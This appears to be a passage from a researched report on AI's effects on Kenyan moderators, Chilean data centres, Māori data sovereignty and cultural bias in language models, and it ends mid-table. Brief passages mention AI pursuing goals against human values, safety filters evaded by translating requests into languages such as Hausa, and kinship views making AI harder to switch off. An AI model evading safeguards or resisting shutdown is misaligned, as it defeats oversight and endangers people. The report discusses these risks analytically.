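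In January 2023 TIME magazine reported that Sama's labellers had read descriptions of murder, torture and child sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama said the fee also had to cover its other costs. The filter made the chatbot safer for its users, but the labelling did some harm to the people who did it. *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) describes others who train AI from the poorest parts of Nairobi.

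Facebook's moderators did similar work with more disturbing images. Some told the Associated Press that they watched horrific content eight hours a day for 60,000 shillings ($414) a month, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. That is about $2.40 an hour for full-time work. They accused Sama of doing little to provide counselling. Facebook and Sama have defended their practices.

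Many moderators came from other African countries because Facebook needed their languages. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a former university science teacher, identified by the pseudonym Wabe, who saw his friends' faces in the material he reviewed after a few weeks in the job. If Sama dismissed migrant workers, they might have to leave Kenya and would then find it hard to pursue a claim there, according to a case history by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

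In December 2024 lawyers filed medical reports with the labour court on 144 former moderators. The head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital had diagnosed all of them with post-traumatic stress disorder.

### The lawsuits against Meta

Daniel Motaung, a South African former moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022. His case and a later one over mass dismissals accuse the companies of human trafficking, unfair dismissal, union busting and violations of privacy and dignity, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) lists them. The main events so far are:

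| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | Motaung sues |
| January 2023 | Sama announces the dismissal of its 260 Facebook moderators |
| February 2023 | The labour court rules that Motaung can sue Meta in Kenya |
| March 2023 | 43 moderators sue over the dismissals, and about 140 more join them later |
| June 2023 | A judge calls Meta the moderators' "true employer" and blocks the dismissals |
| October 2023 | Settlement talks collapse |
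| September 2024 | The Court of Appeal rejects Meta's appeals in both cases |
| February 2026 | The labour court postpones its rulings in both cases |
| April 2026 | The labour court rules in favour of 187 moderators |

Meta argued that it was not based in Kenya and had not employed the moderators. According to the legal blog Conflict of Laws, the judge disagreed, partly because the moderators reviewed posts with Facebook's own software. NTV Kenya's *Court holds Meta the “true employer” of 260 moderators* described the ruling as a major blow to using outsourcing to avoid responsibility. If other courts followed it, a company that controls how people work could not escape its duties to them by hiring them through a contractor.

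The moderators have had more success in establishing law than in winning money. In December 2023 a judge found that Meta was not in contempt of court for failing to pay them, DW's *Kenya* (2023) reported. They want $1.6 billion, according to TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya*. That would be more than $8 million each, so it is probably an opening demand. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that another 30 have sued for 3.6 billion shillings. The April ruling, reported in Ground News' *Kenya* (2026), evidently did not end the dispute. In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026).

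Kenya's government wants the jobs that companies like Sama provide. Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) report in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* that the dispute over Sama reached President William Ruto, who told a public meeting in December 2024 that nobody would take such companies to court again because the law had changed. The bill was still before the Senate at the time. In *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) argues that the government has in effect taken Meta's side.

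Gathimba discusses a third case, in which the harm comes from the platform's algorithms. In 2021 Facebook posts accused Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian chemistry professor, of links to Tigrayan rebels. Three weeks after the first post, gunmen followed him home and killed him. His son and two other petitioners say that Meta's algorithms amplified hateful posts during the war in Tigray. Badly supported moderation could therefore harm both the moderators and the people the posts attack.

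Ruto's worry about losing the work is realistic. By 2025 a Meta contractor was employing moderators in Ghana, where lawyers were preparing similar claims. If one country raises its standards alone, the work and its problems may move to another, which is a reason for African governments to regulate outsourcing together.

### African strategies and languages

African governments have worked together on AI mainly to reduce the risk of being left out. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, describes AI as a way to advance development and calls for investment in data, computing, skills and research. It also discusses risks such as bias, job losses and harm to African cultures. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, about fifty countries backed the non-binding Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which proposed a continental AI council and a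 fund with a target of $60 billion.

Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, addresses both arguments. It began in 2019, and its name roughly means "we build together" in isiZulu. Its members wanted translation software for languages that large companies had neglected, and they involved speakers without formal training in collecting and checking the data. Their 2020 paper *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* reported results for more than 30 languages.

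Open data creates a new problem, though, because the companies that ignored these languages can use it for free. African legal scholars have responded with the Nwulite Obodo licence, which requires more in return from users in rich countries than from those in developing ones. The licence will help only if someone can prove that a company trained a model on the data.

### What young adults want

In 2026, the charity Restless Development and academics at Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge surveyed 1,864 people aged 18 to 35. The survey covered Angola, Kenya, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia, Zimbabwe, India and Nepal, with the United Kingdom for comparison. In an article that Stuff republished, the researchers report that nearly 80 per cent expected AI to improve their education. Half expected better economic opportunities within five years, though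 only 14 per cent already earned money directly from AI. In each country, between 32 and 50 per cent worried about their future income.

Many respondents feared that practical barriers would leave them out. In every African country surveyed except Nigeria, more than half said that the cost of mobile data limited their use of AI. Some called AI tools "Americanised". A Ugandan woman said that AI barely knows how to spell Luganda, and a student in Zimbabwe made a similar complaint about Shona.

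But the people who used AI most were also the most worried about who owns their data, how powerful AI companies are, and how those companies treat their workers. This is evidence that concern about exploitation is not limited to Western academics. It also fits the finding from India that familiarity with AI can bring anxiety as well as enthusiasm. Most respondents saw safety as more a problem of governance than of technology, and they overwhelmingly wanted governments, not companies, to set the rules.

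The sample probably contains too many keen users, since two-thirds used AI every day. It also averaged fewer than 190 people per country, so chance alone could move a national figure by about seven points. In Pew's 2025 survey, few Kenyan or Nigerian adults were mainly excited about AI.

A survey by the FII Institute, a Saudi foundation, found even more optimism. TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa* reports that 92 per cent of the survey's Nigerian and Ghanaian respondents called AI tools important in their daily lives, compared with 23 per cent in France. The 92 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the cost of data. Across all 32 countries surveyed, 77 per cent of respondents wanted their country to build its own AI, so the wish for independence is common well beyond Africa.

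### Catastrophe as an African concern

Some African researchers see catastrophic AI risk as a concern for poorer countries as well as rich ones. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), Cecil Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan take seriously the danger that highly capable AI could pursue goals that conflict with human values and cause global damage. Most proposals for preventing this focus on the United States, China and Europe. The three researchers argue that countries in the Global South can also influence the outcome, through their part in building and using advanced models and through coalitions like those that have shaped earlier international rules.

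*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) starts with more immediate dangers, including election deepfakes, job losses and dependence on foreign data and computing. It proposes an African AI safety institute, an early warning system and tests of AI models in more than 25 African languages. These tests also matter for the most severe risks, because if a model's safeguards block requests for help with a weapon in English but not in Hausa, anyone can get around them by translating the request.

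An African government with few specialists may have to choose between studying loss of control over AI and fixing a faulty welfare database. But a catastrophe that began elsewhere would still affect African countries, and those with weak hospitals and power grids would find it harder to recover. Kenya joined the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, while its courts were still hearing cases brought by content moderators.

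### Google and the water of Cerrillos

In Latin America, the best-documented disputes are about land and water. Chile has 36 data centres in operation and 34 more planned, mostly on the outskirts of Santiago, according to *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* (Belaich, 2026). Google has not yet built the most famous one, a $200 million project in the Santiago district of Cerrillos.

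Chile's environmental authority approved Google's data centre project in February 2020. Google planned to use 169 litres of groundwater a second to cool its servers, according to Roa Núñez (2026) in *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones*. At full use that is 14.6 million litres a day, in a country that had been short of rain for a decade. Semafor reported 7.6 million litres, but the same figure had circulated for Google's project in Uruguay, so someone may have confused the two.

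Fourteen residents and the municipality challenged the permit. In 2022 Google said it would cool the servers with air instead, and the municipality and all but one of the residents withdrew. The permit still covered the original design, so Google's promise didn't settle the case, and in February 2024 the environmental court partly annulled the permit. According to the Climate Case Chart summary, the authority had not ruled out serious harm to the aquifer and should have considered how climate change and the long drought would affect it. In September 2024 Google dropped the design and announced that "a new process will start from scratch", according to CBS News' *Google halts plan for $200 million data center in Chile*.

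The new process was much shorter than the old one, because Chilean law does not require an assessment for data centres as such. It requires one for certain features that they usually have. *Sentencia R 271 2020* (2024), the court's judgment, records that the first project had needed an assessment because of its power line. A decree of January 2026 changed the limits:

| Feature | Old limit | New limit | Google's new plan |
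|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel stored on site | 80 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes | 695.9 tonnes |
| High-voltage power line | any length | 2 km | 400 m |

Google's plan now fell below both limits, and on 16 October 2026 the authority decided that it needed no assessment. The site will have 44 diesel generators with a combined capacity of 120 megawatts. Power stations above three megawatts need an assessment, but the authority accepted that these generators were only for backup, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026).

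The residents won the argument about water, since the new cooling system uses none, but they no longer had the right to take part in the decision. In August, residents' groups and university law clinics petitioned the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, saying that the authority rules on such requests using only the company's own information and that outsiders cannot appeal. They also noted that the decree raised the limits for storing fuel, which data centres do, but not for producing it. This suggests that officials had data centres in mind, although it doesn't prove that Google asked for the change.

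El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026) reported that opponents now talk about noise, heat and possible diesel leaks into the aquifer, and want the regional government to pay for an independent study. Their claims about heat remain uncertain without such a study. Water may be a smaller problem nationally than in Cerrillos. El Mercurio, a leading Chilean newspaper, concluded in September that the country's data centres so far use "not that much" water, in an article listed as GDA's *¿Qué tanta agua usan los data centers hoy en Chile?*.

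The left-wing government of Gabriel Boric issued the decree, and its right-wing successor has set up a working group to speed up data centres. The mayor of Puente Alto, another part of the capital, said he didn't want a repeat of Cerrillos there, according to CNN Chile's *No queremos que en Puente Alto ocurra lo mismo que en Cerrillos*. Fear of missing investment seems to have mattered more than ideology to both national governments.

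### Similar disputes elsewhere

Residents north of Santiago lost a challenge to an Amazon data centre in 2026. They had argued that its permit ignored the power line the centre would need, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon's Chile Data Center Moves Ahead After Residents Lose Environmental Challenge* (2026).

In Uruguay, a researcher had to go to court to learn how much water Google planned to use. The figure came out in 2023, when a drought had turned Montevideo's tap water salty, and protesters immediately linked the two. Google later switched to air cooling and a smaller design, and began building in 2024. In the dry Mexican state of Querétaro, activists complain that officials reveal little about how much water a cluster of new data centres will use. In north-eastern Brazil, the Anacé, an Indigenous people, say that nobody properly consulted them about a data centre for TikTok in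 Caucaia, a municipality with frequent droughts.

Secrecy comes up in these disputes nearly as often as water use. Residents who can't find out how much water a project will use have to assume the worst, and companies then complain that the residents' fears are exaggerated.

### Latam-GPT and Brazil's AI bill

Latin Americans have also tried to build AI themselves. In February 2026 Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence launched Latam-GPT, an open language model developed with institutions across the region. Its makers wanted a model that reflects Latin American history, law and ways of speaking, and they wanted the region to have the skills to build one.

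The claim to AI sovereignty is only partly convincing. The developers adapted Meta's Llama model and trained it on Amazon's cloud, with a budget of about half a million dollars. They control the data and the resulting model, but not the hardware or the original model. They are sovereign in the sense that they can inspect and change the AI, but they still depend on foreign suppliers. This approach may still be the best value for a region that can't match the spending of American companies.

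Brazil has tried to gain control over data through law. In July 2024 its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. It lifted the ban two months later, after Meta promised to inform users and make it easier for them to opt out.

Like the European Union's AI Act, Brazil's AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, would sort AI systems by risk and ban some uses. It would also give people the right to an explanation and to human review of important decisions. Musicians and writers fought for a rule requiring developers to pay for the works they use in training, and technology companies opposed it. Industry groups warned that the bill would make Brazil fall behind other countries. To win votes, senators removed social media recommendation algorithms from the list of high-risk systems. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies set up a special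 committee in 2025 but did not vote on the bill that year. In September 2025, while the bill was still before the Chamber, the government offered tax breaks to attract data centres.

### Two continents, and how far the cases go

Economic position explains well why the two continents' best-known disputes differ. Nairobi has many educated English speakers who will work for low wages, while Chile has plentiful solar power and a stable grid. Companies went to each place for what it could supply cheaply, and people complained about what the companies took. Language also matters. Most Latin Americans speak Spanish or Portuguese, so one model can serve much of the region, whereas Africans speak around 2,000 languages.

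Institutions determined which complaints got a hearing. Kenya has a labour court and Chile has environmental courts, and judges in both countries ruled against some of the world's richest companies. Both governments then tried to make such cases harder to bring. This sequence fits badly with a simple story of foreign domination, although Tania Rodríguez, from the Cerrillos movement, uses similar language in Rüsberg's *We saw a state apparatus completely subordinated to corporate interests*, an interview for an Indian magazine. Culture explains little here, since people in very different societies objected to low pay, trauma and the loss of water.

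These cases are good evidence of how harm happens, including two mechanisms that surveys would have missed. In Nairobi, a chain of contracts separated the company that designed the work from the one that was accountable for it. In Cerrillos, changing two numbers removed a whole project from public scrutiny.

The cases are poor evidence of how common the harm is, because a dispute becomes famous only if someone sues, campaigns or talks to a journalist. The 144 diagnosed moderators had volunteered for assessment and had a claim for damages. Still, if all of them were among the 260 moderators Sama dismissed, and the diagnoses are right, at least 55 per cent of that workforce was ill. No such minimum exists for Kenyan labellers in general, many of whom handle only harmless material such as photographs of traffic. Researchers could interview a random sample from several companies' payrolls to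 estimate how common injuries are among them. The harm in Chile is easier to assess, because researchers could check how many of the 34 planned data centres now fall below the new limits.

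## Indigenous peoples: data ownership and other accounts of what AI is

The Anacé in Brazil object to what a data centre might do to their water, while the best-known Māori complaint in Newzealand, or Aotearoa, is about how AI companies have used recordings of people's voices. The theory of data colonialism compares taking data to taking land, and people whose ancestors lost land to colonists have reason to take the comparison literally. In November 2026 the Māori technologist Amber Craig likened the behaviour of AI systems to the Doctrine of Discovery, under which European powers claimed land where other people already lived (Hill, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, 2026).

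The UN estimates that about 476 million Indigenous people live in some 90 countries. They have no common view of AI, and the Māori, Cree and Lakota writers best known for their work on it often face disagreement within their own communities.

### Data sovereignty and open data

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their people, lands, languages and knowledge. Privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR mostly protect individuals, but a song or a DNA sample can concern a whole family or tribe, no matter who agreed to share it. Supporters often cite the UN's non-binding 2007 declaration on the rights of Indigenous peoples, which says they have the right to control and protect their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. Craig describes information as a living *taonga*, or treasure, which people look after rather than own.

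The best-known rules for putting this right into practice are the CARE principles. An international group of Indigenous data networks drew them up, and Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, published them formally:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data as a group.
- Authority to control: they decide who may collect and use the data, and for what.
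- Responsibility: anyone who works with the data must show how the work supports the people concerned.
- Ethics: the rights and wellbeing of Indigenous peoples come first at every stage, including later reuse.

Many scientists already follow the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* presents the two sets of principles as complementary, and they can be, because "accessible" may mean accessible with permission. The CARE principles conflict with open data in the stronger sense, where anyone may use the data for any purpose, because a community that publishes its data this way gives up its authority to control them. For example, in some radio recordings, Māori elders talk about forgotten plants that relieve pain. If the transcripts were public, a drug company could search them for ideas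 and owe the elders' families nothing.

Closing data also prevents other researchers from checking results and speakers of other small languages from building on the work. The CARE principles don't specify who within a people has authority over data, which an elder's family, a tribal council and a radio station might all claim.

### How Te Hiku Media built its speech recognition

Te Hiku Media is a radio station in Kaitāia, in New Zealand's far north, owned by five *iwi* (tribes). Since the 1990s it has recorded native speakers of Māori, partly to help revive a language that the state had tried for generations to replace with English. Its staff wanted software to transcribe the archive, and building it required many examples of speech matched with text.

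In 2018 they asked the public for help. In ten days more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases aloud, producing more than 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. That averages about seven minutes per person. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that the training data later grew from about 400 hours to 5,000.

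Engineers measure speech recognition by its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Te Hiku's rate fell from 27 per cent to 10 per cent. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, says they wrote their own test, Te Taumata, because they considered FLEURS, a standard multilingual test, full of mistakes. FLEURS uses sentences translated from Wikipedia, and one translator used a word for physical or emotional weight to describe heavy traffic.

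| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori part) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |

The part of Te Taumata that matters most to Te Hiku has four speakers born before 1930, who learned Māori in homes with little English. As the software improved on their speech, it got worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues see this as further evidence that FLEURS is unsuitable, though the software may also have become worse at formal, translated sentences.

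Te Hiku keeps Te Taumata private to protect its community's control over it, but shares tools and tests with some researchers who ask to collaborate. In practice, this conflicts with open data. Te Hiku built the software, wrote the test and marked the results, so an outsider can't easily confirm the 10 per cent figure.

Community control also changed what counted as a serious error. Native speakers in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like *hakarongo*. One new version had a lower error rate overall but began to misspell such words, and turned *whakamua* (forward) into the meaningless *haka mua*. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had caused the problem. A company that looked only at the average error rate would probably have released this version, but Leoni and colleagues held it back until they had fixed the problem, partly by adding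 about 90 hours of recordings rich in regional speech.

### The guardianship licence and Whisper

Te Hiku publicly opposed efforts by Lionbridge, an American translation company, to collect Māori speech, and refused to hand over its own recordings. Its staff argued that schools had punished their grandparents for speaking Māori, and that foreign companies would now sell the language back to their descendants.

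Te Hiku Media based its *Kaitiakitanga License* on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. It promised people who gave recordings that it would use them only for the benefit of Māori. Under the licence, people or groups who submit recordings to Te Hiku's transcription service keep guardianship of them, and may let Te Hiku use them to improve the software if Māori custom allows it. Te Hiku keeps guardianship of the software. The licence rejects simple open access, by which "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

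A licence binds only those who accept it. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori. That was about 0.2 per cent of Whisper's data, but more than three times what Te Hiku had started with. OpenAI did not list the speakers or websites, so Māori could not tell whose voices the company had used.

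Te Hiku's staff responded with *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They asked who had given OpenAI the data, and who had given it the right to make something from the data and release it for anyone to use. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, a user called mmitchell asked in *Māori language governance & removal* for Whisper to be retrained without Māori. The first person to reply pointed out that the request was on the page of an English-only version. Even if OpenAI had agreed, it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

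By 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity could all write fluent Māori, according to *Māori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026). This is useful to learners with no teacher nearby, but the chatbots write the standard form used in schools and on television. Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, objects that foreign companies increasingly control how Māori pass on their knowledge. *AI Music Scraping Sparks Fears for Indigenous Cultural Rights* (Husband, 2026) reports similar worries among artists about AI companies' use of Māori, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander music.

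Keegan and his student Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from less than eight hours of recordings by one woman, Ngaringi Katipa. When 68 fluent speakers tried to tell the synthetic voice from the real one, they were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Under ordinary intellectual property law the voice belongs to Katipa, but Keegan says that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective. He is discussing guardianship with her three tribes instead of releasing the voice publicly.

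### Does culture explain the refusal?

Japanese voice actors also object to companies that copy voices without permission, so people can make this complaint without a Māori idea of treasure or guardianship. Culture explains the remedies better than the complaint, since the Japanese actors want control over their own voices, while Keegan wants to place one woman's voice under the care of three tribes.

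The size of a language group and its funding probably matter as well. Catalan speakers also remember a state that suppressed their language, yet a publicly funded project in Barcelona releases Catalan speech tools openly so that companies will use them. Catalan has millions of speakers, whereas Duncan and colleagues count about 71,000 highly proficient speakers of Māori. A small group has more to fear from a company that becomes the main source of its language.

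Some Māori think the criticism of foreign companies is selective. The commentator Karaitiana Taiuru argues that nobody protests until an outsider threatens a Māori-owned business, and that Māori may be the worst offenders in commercialising their own language. He mentions an online dictionary that charges its users, and translators who coined Māori terms for Android phones and Samsung printers but didn't share them.

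### Machines as relatives

Other Indigenous writers have asked what AI is and what people owe it. In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Lewis, Arista and colleagues criticise the assumption that AI should serve human flourishing above all. They draw on Hawaiian, Plains Cree and Lakota thought to propose bringing machines into the circle of relationships that already includes animals, rivers and stones.

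Archer Pechawis wrote the Cree part. The Plains Cree language divides things into animate and inanimate. A record player is animate but a record is not, and some toys are animate only while a child is playing with them. Both kinds have a place in *wahkohtowin*, or kinship. When Pechawis asked the language keeper Keith Goulet whether Cree people could accept an AI as kin, Goulet immediately explained how to address one. A younger AI would be *nisîmis*, "my younger brother or sister". Goulet said he would accept an AI as kin himself, but would treat it differently from a grandchild, just as he would treat a baby giraffe differently.

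Suzanne Kite's Lakota account of AI starts with stones, which her family regards as ancestors that can speak and help. In Lakota thought, humans can't create spirits, so an engineer could not give a machine one, though its materials might already have them. Because computers contain metals and minerals, Kite concludes that a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the mines. On this view, exploitation at the mines is part of what AI is, though an engineer might treat it as a side effect.

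Popular accounts of Japan use animism to explain why people there like robots, but Kite and Pechawis are more interested in duties than in affection. Pechawis fears machines that serve governments and companies with the values that led to genocide against Indigenous peoples. He is not worried about a rogue machine destroying humanity. His fear would remain even if engineers completely solved the problem of loss of control and every system obeyed its owner.

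### Could kinship excuse the manufacturer?

A company that describes its chatbot as a relative with a will of its own could blame the chatbot for the harm it does. Pope Leo raised a similar concern when he warned that legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility. A maker of companion chatbots could also use talk of family to sell subscriptions.

Kite's answer appears in the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (Lewis, 2020), a collection that came out of two workshops in Hawaiʻi. She models the building of a computer on the building of a Lakota sweat lodge, a place for prayer and purification. The builder first studies with people who know about computing, ethics and mining, and then asks whether the computer is needed. The builder then identifies everyone it will affect, including people near the mines, and gives something back for what is taken,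 such as fair wages and the repair of damaged land. In this account, kinship adds to the maker's duties, which continue while the object is in use and after its life ends.

This answers the objection in principle, but the protocol has no means of enforcement, and Kite says that parts of it would require radical changes in how technology companies work. A company could adopt the word "kin" and ignore the rest. Treating AI as kin could also make it harder to control. If people owe a machine respect, they may hesitate to switch it off, and neither text includes a rule for a machine that is kin but dangerous. Kite does plan for the end of a device's life, but her concern is repair and recycling.

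Indigenous control would not rule out surveillance either. In the same collection, Michael Running Wolf, a Northern Cheyenne engineer, imagines an independent Hawaiʻi where every visitor must use an AI guide. The guide teaches them history, penalises the use of other languages in most public settings, and uses social credit scores to encourage respectful behaviour. The European Union might well ban such a system as social scoring.

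### Who speaks for whom

The UN made AI the theme of its International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples in August 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres said AI could help preserve endangered languages and map ancestral lands, but would repeat old patterns of exclusion if Indigenous peoples had no real part in it. A month earlier, the UN's expert body on Indigenous rights discussed a study of Indigenous peoples' right to data. The ITU, the UN's agency for digital technology, has publicised Te Hiku's work, including an app for practising Māori pronunciation.

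Many Indigenous technologists share this hope. *Who Owns the Future?* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that Dan Te Whenua Walker, a Māori technology leader, wants Indigenous communities to help shape AI and not just consume it. Keegan hopes to build a separate language model for each tribe.

The position paper is weaker evidence of what communities think. Its organisers invited 35 people from New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific because of their interest in Indigenous culture and advanced technology. None came from Asia, where most of the world's Indigenous people live, and the contributors say that they don't speak for their communities. When Pechawis suggested at a dinner party in 2018 that AI could be kin, most of his guests, who were mainly Native people from several nations, opposed the idea, some vehemently. One later wrote to him that AI was already an "exploitative, capitalist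 technology". Goulet also thought that many Cree people would reject the idea.

Te Hiku has a better claim to represent people, because five tribes own it and more than 2,500 volunteers signed up to record their voices for it. But its mandate is strongest in the far north. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours northern speech, and a speaker from Waikato might not want Te Hiku to decide what good Māori sounds like.

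## Tests of whether AI models carry Western values

Te Hiku Media objects to what foreign companies put into their AI models. Many governments worry more that a few American models, with hundreds of millions of users abroad, will spread American or Western values in place of local ones. Putin has raised this concern about Russia, and Latam-GPT's supporters argued for it partly because they wanted a model with local knowledge and ways of speaking. A model could cause this kind of harm even when it works as its makers intended and nobody misuses it.

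Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, suggest that people who draft emails with a chatbot may seem more trusting, or more committed to gender equality, than they are. They also cite evidence that writing with a model can temporarily shift the writer's own views. Most research has instead focused on how closely models' answers resemble Western opinions, which is easier to test.

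### How a test works

Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question that a survey has already put to people in many countries. They record how much probability the model assigns to each answer, then compare this spread with the spread of answers in each country. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, scored similarity as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If P is the model's spread, Q is the country's and M is the average of the two, then:

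similarity = 1 − √(½D(P, M) + ½D(Q, M))

The Jensen-Shannon distance between two distributions of answers, P and Q, is the square root of the average of D(P, M) and D(Q, M), where M is the average of P and Q. D(P, M) is the sum, over all the answers, of p × log₂(p ÷ m), where p and m are the shares that P and M give to an answer. The distance is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

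One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent, whereas 41.2 per cent of Americans chose it. If everyone else chose democracy, the calculation is:

| | Strong economy | Good democracy | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (P) | 0.0135 | 0.9865 | 0.267 |
| Americans (Q) | 0.412 | 0.588 | 0.145 |
| Average (M) | 0.213 | 0.787 | |

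The two D values average 0.206, the square root of which is 0.454, so the similarity is about 0.55. For Russians, 83.08 per cent of whom chose the economy, the similarity is only 0.22. A country's overall score is its average similarity over all the questions.

On this question, the model's answers are closer to Americans' than to Russians', but not very close to either. The model put nearly all its probability on one answer, while people in both countries were divided. A model can therefore score low because it is too certain, as well as because its values are foreign.

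### Three early studies

Durmus and her co-authors at Anthropic asked one of the company's models 2,556 questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of speakers of those languages.

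Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond had more effect, but could produce a stereotype. About 31 per cent of both Russians and Americans said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8 per cent by default and 73.9 per cent when asked how a Russian would reply.

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The more a nation's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (a correlation of −0.70). But the resemblance was more strongly correlated with income per person (0.85), so GPT's answers may reflect the opinions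 of rich societies as much as those of Western ones.

The same study also tested GPT's thinking style by having it choose which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, belong together. People in Western countries more often pair hair with beard, because they are the same kind of thing, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's choices were most like those of Dutch, Finnish, Swedish and Irish people.

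Tao's team placed five versions of GPT on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which uses ten survey questions to position countries on two scales. One runs from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and personal wellbeing, and the other runs from traditional to secular values. All five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Of the 107 countries and territories, Finland was the closest to GPT-4o and Jordan was the furthest, so it is not quite accurate to describe the results as "American values".

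Telling GPT-4o to answer as an average person from a given country improved the match for 71 per cent of countries. It reduced the average distance on the map from 2.42 to 1.57, but the results for individual countries varied enormously:

| | Distance by default | Distance when told to answer as someone from there |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

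The most likely cause of the Western lean is the training data. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) notes that people outside rich Western countries are less likely to use the internet or to write things that AI companies can easily collect. The people who rate models' answers during training also matter, and for the model that Durmus and her co-authors tested, they were mostly North Americans.

### Newer models, more languages

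Chinese models can also lean Western. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the map test with twelve models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi-Chinese project. Two models refused so many questions that they couldn't be placed on the map. The other ten, including four Chinese models, landed in its self-expression half, and the Chinese model Yi-6B was about 0.5 units from GPT-4o. American companies' choices therefore can't be the whole explanation. Chinese developers presumably train their models on much of the same English text.

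Nguyen and Ahmad's instructions were in English, which may have affected their results. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) tested two American and two Chinese models in their home languages. Each pair as a whole reflected its home culture, although DeepSeek's answers differed from what Hofstede's scores for China would predict.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model Qwen3 in seven languages. Translating the questions alone moved three of the four models' answers slightly further from those of the people who speak the language. Asking the models how someone from the country would answer worked better, and for GPT-5.4 it reduced the average gap between its answers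 and the public's from 0.343 to 0.270 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The models were good at predicting how religious a population is but poor at predicting its trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 failed to predict China's unusually high trust. It also overestimated how optimistic Argentinians and Colombians are about science and technology, which is a good reason not to replace a survey about AI with a model.

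Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three models built for particular languages: Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. The table shows how much the gap shrank when they asked each model how someone from the country would answer.

| Language | Local model | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
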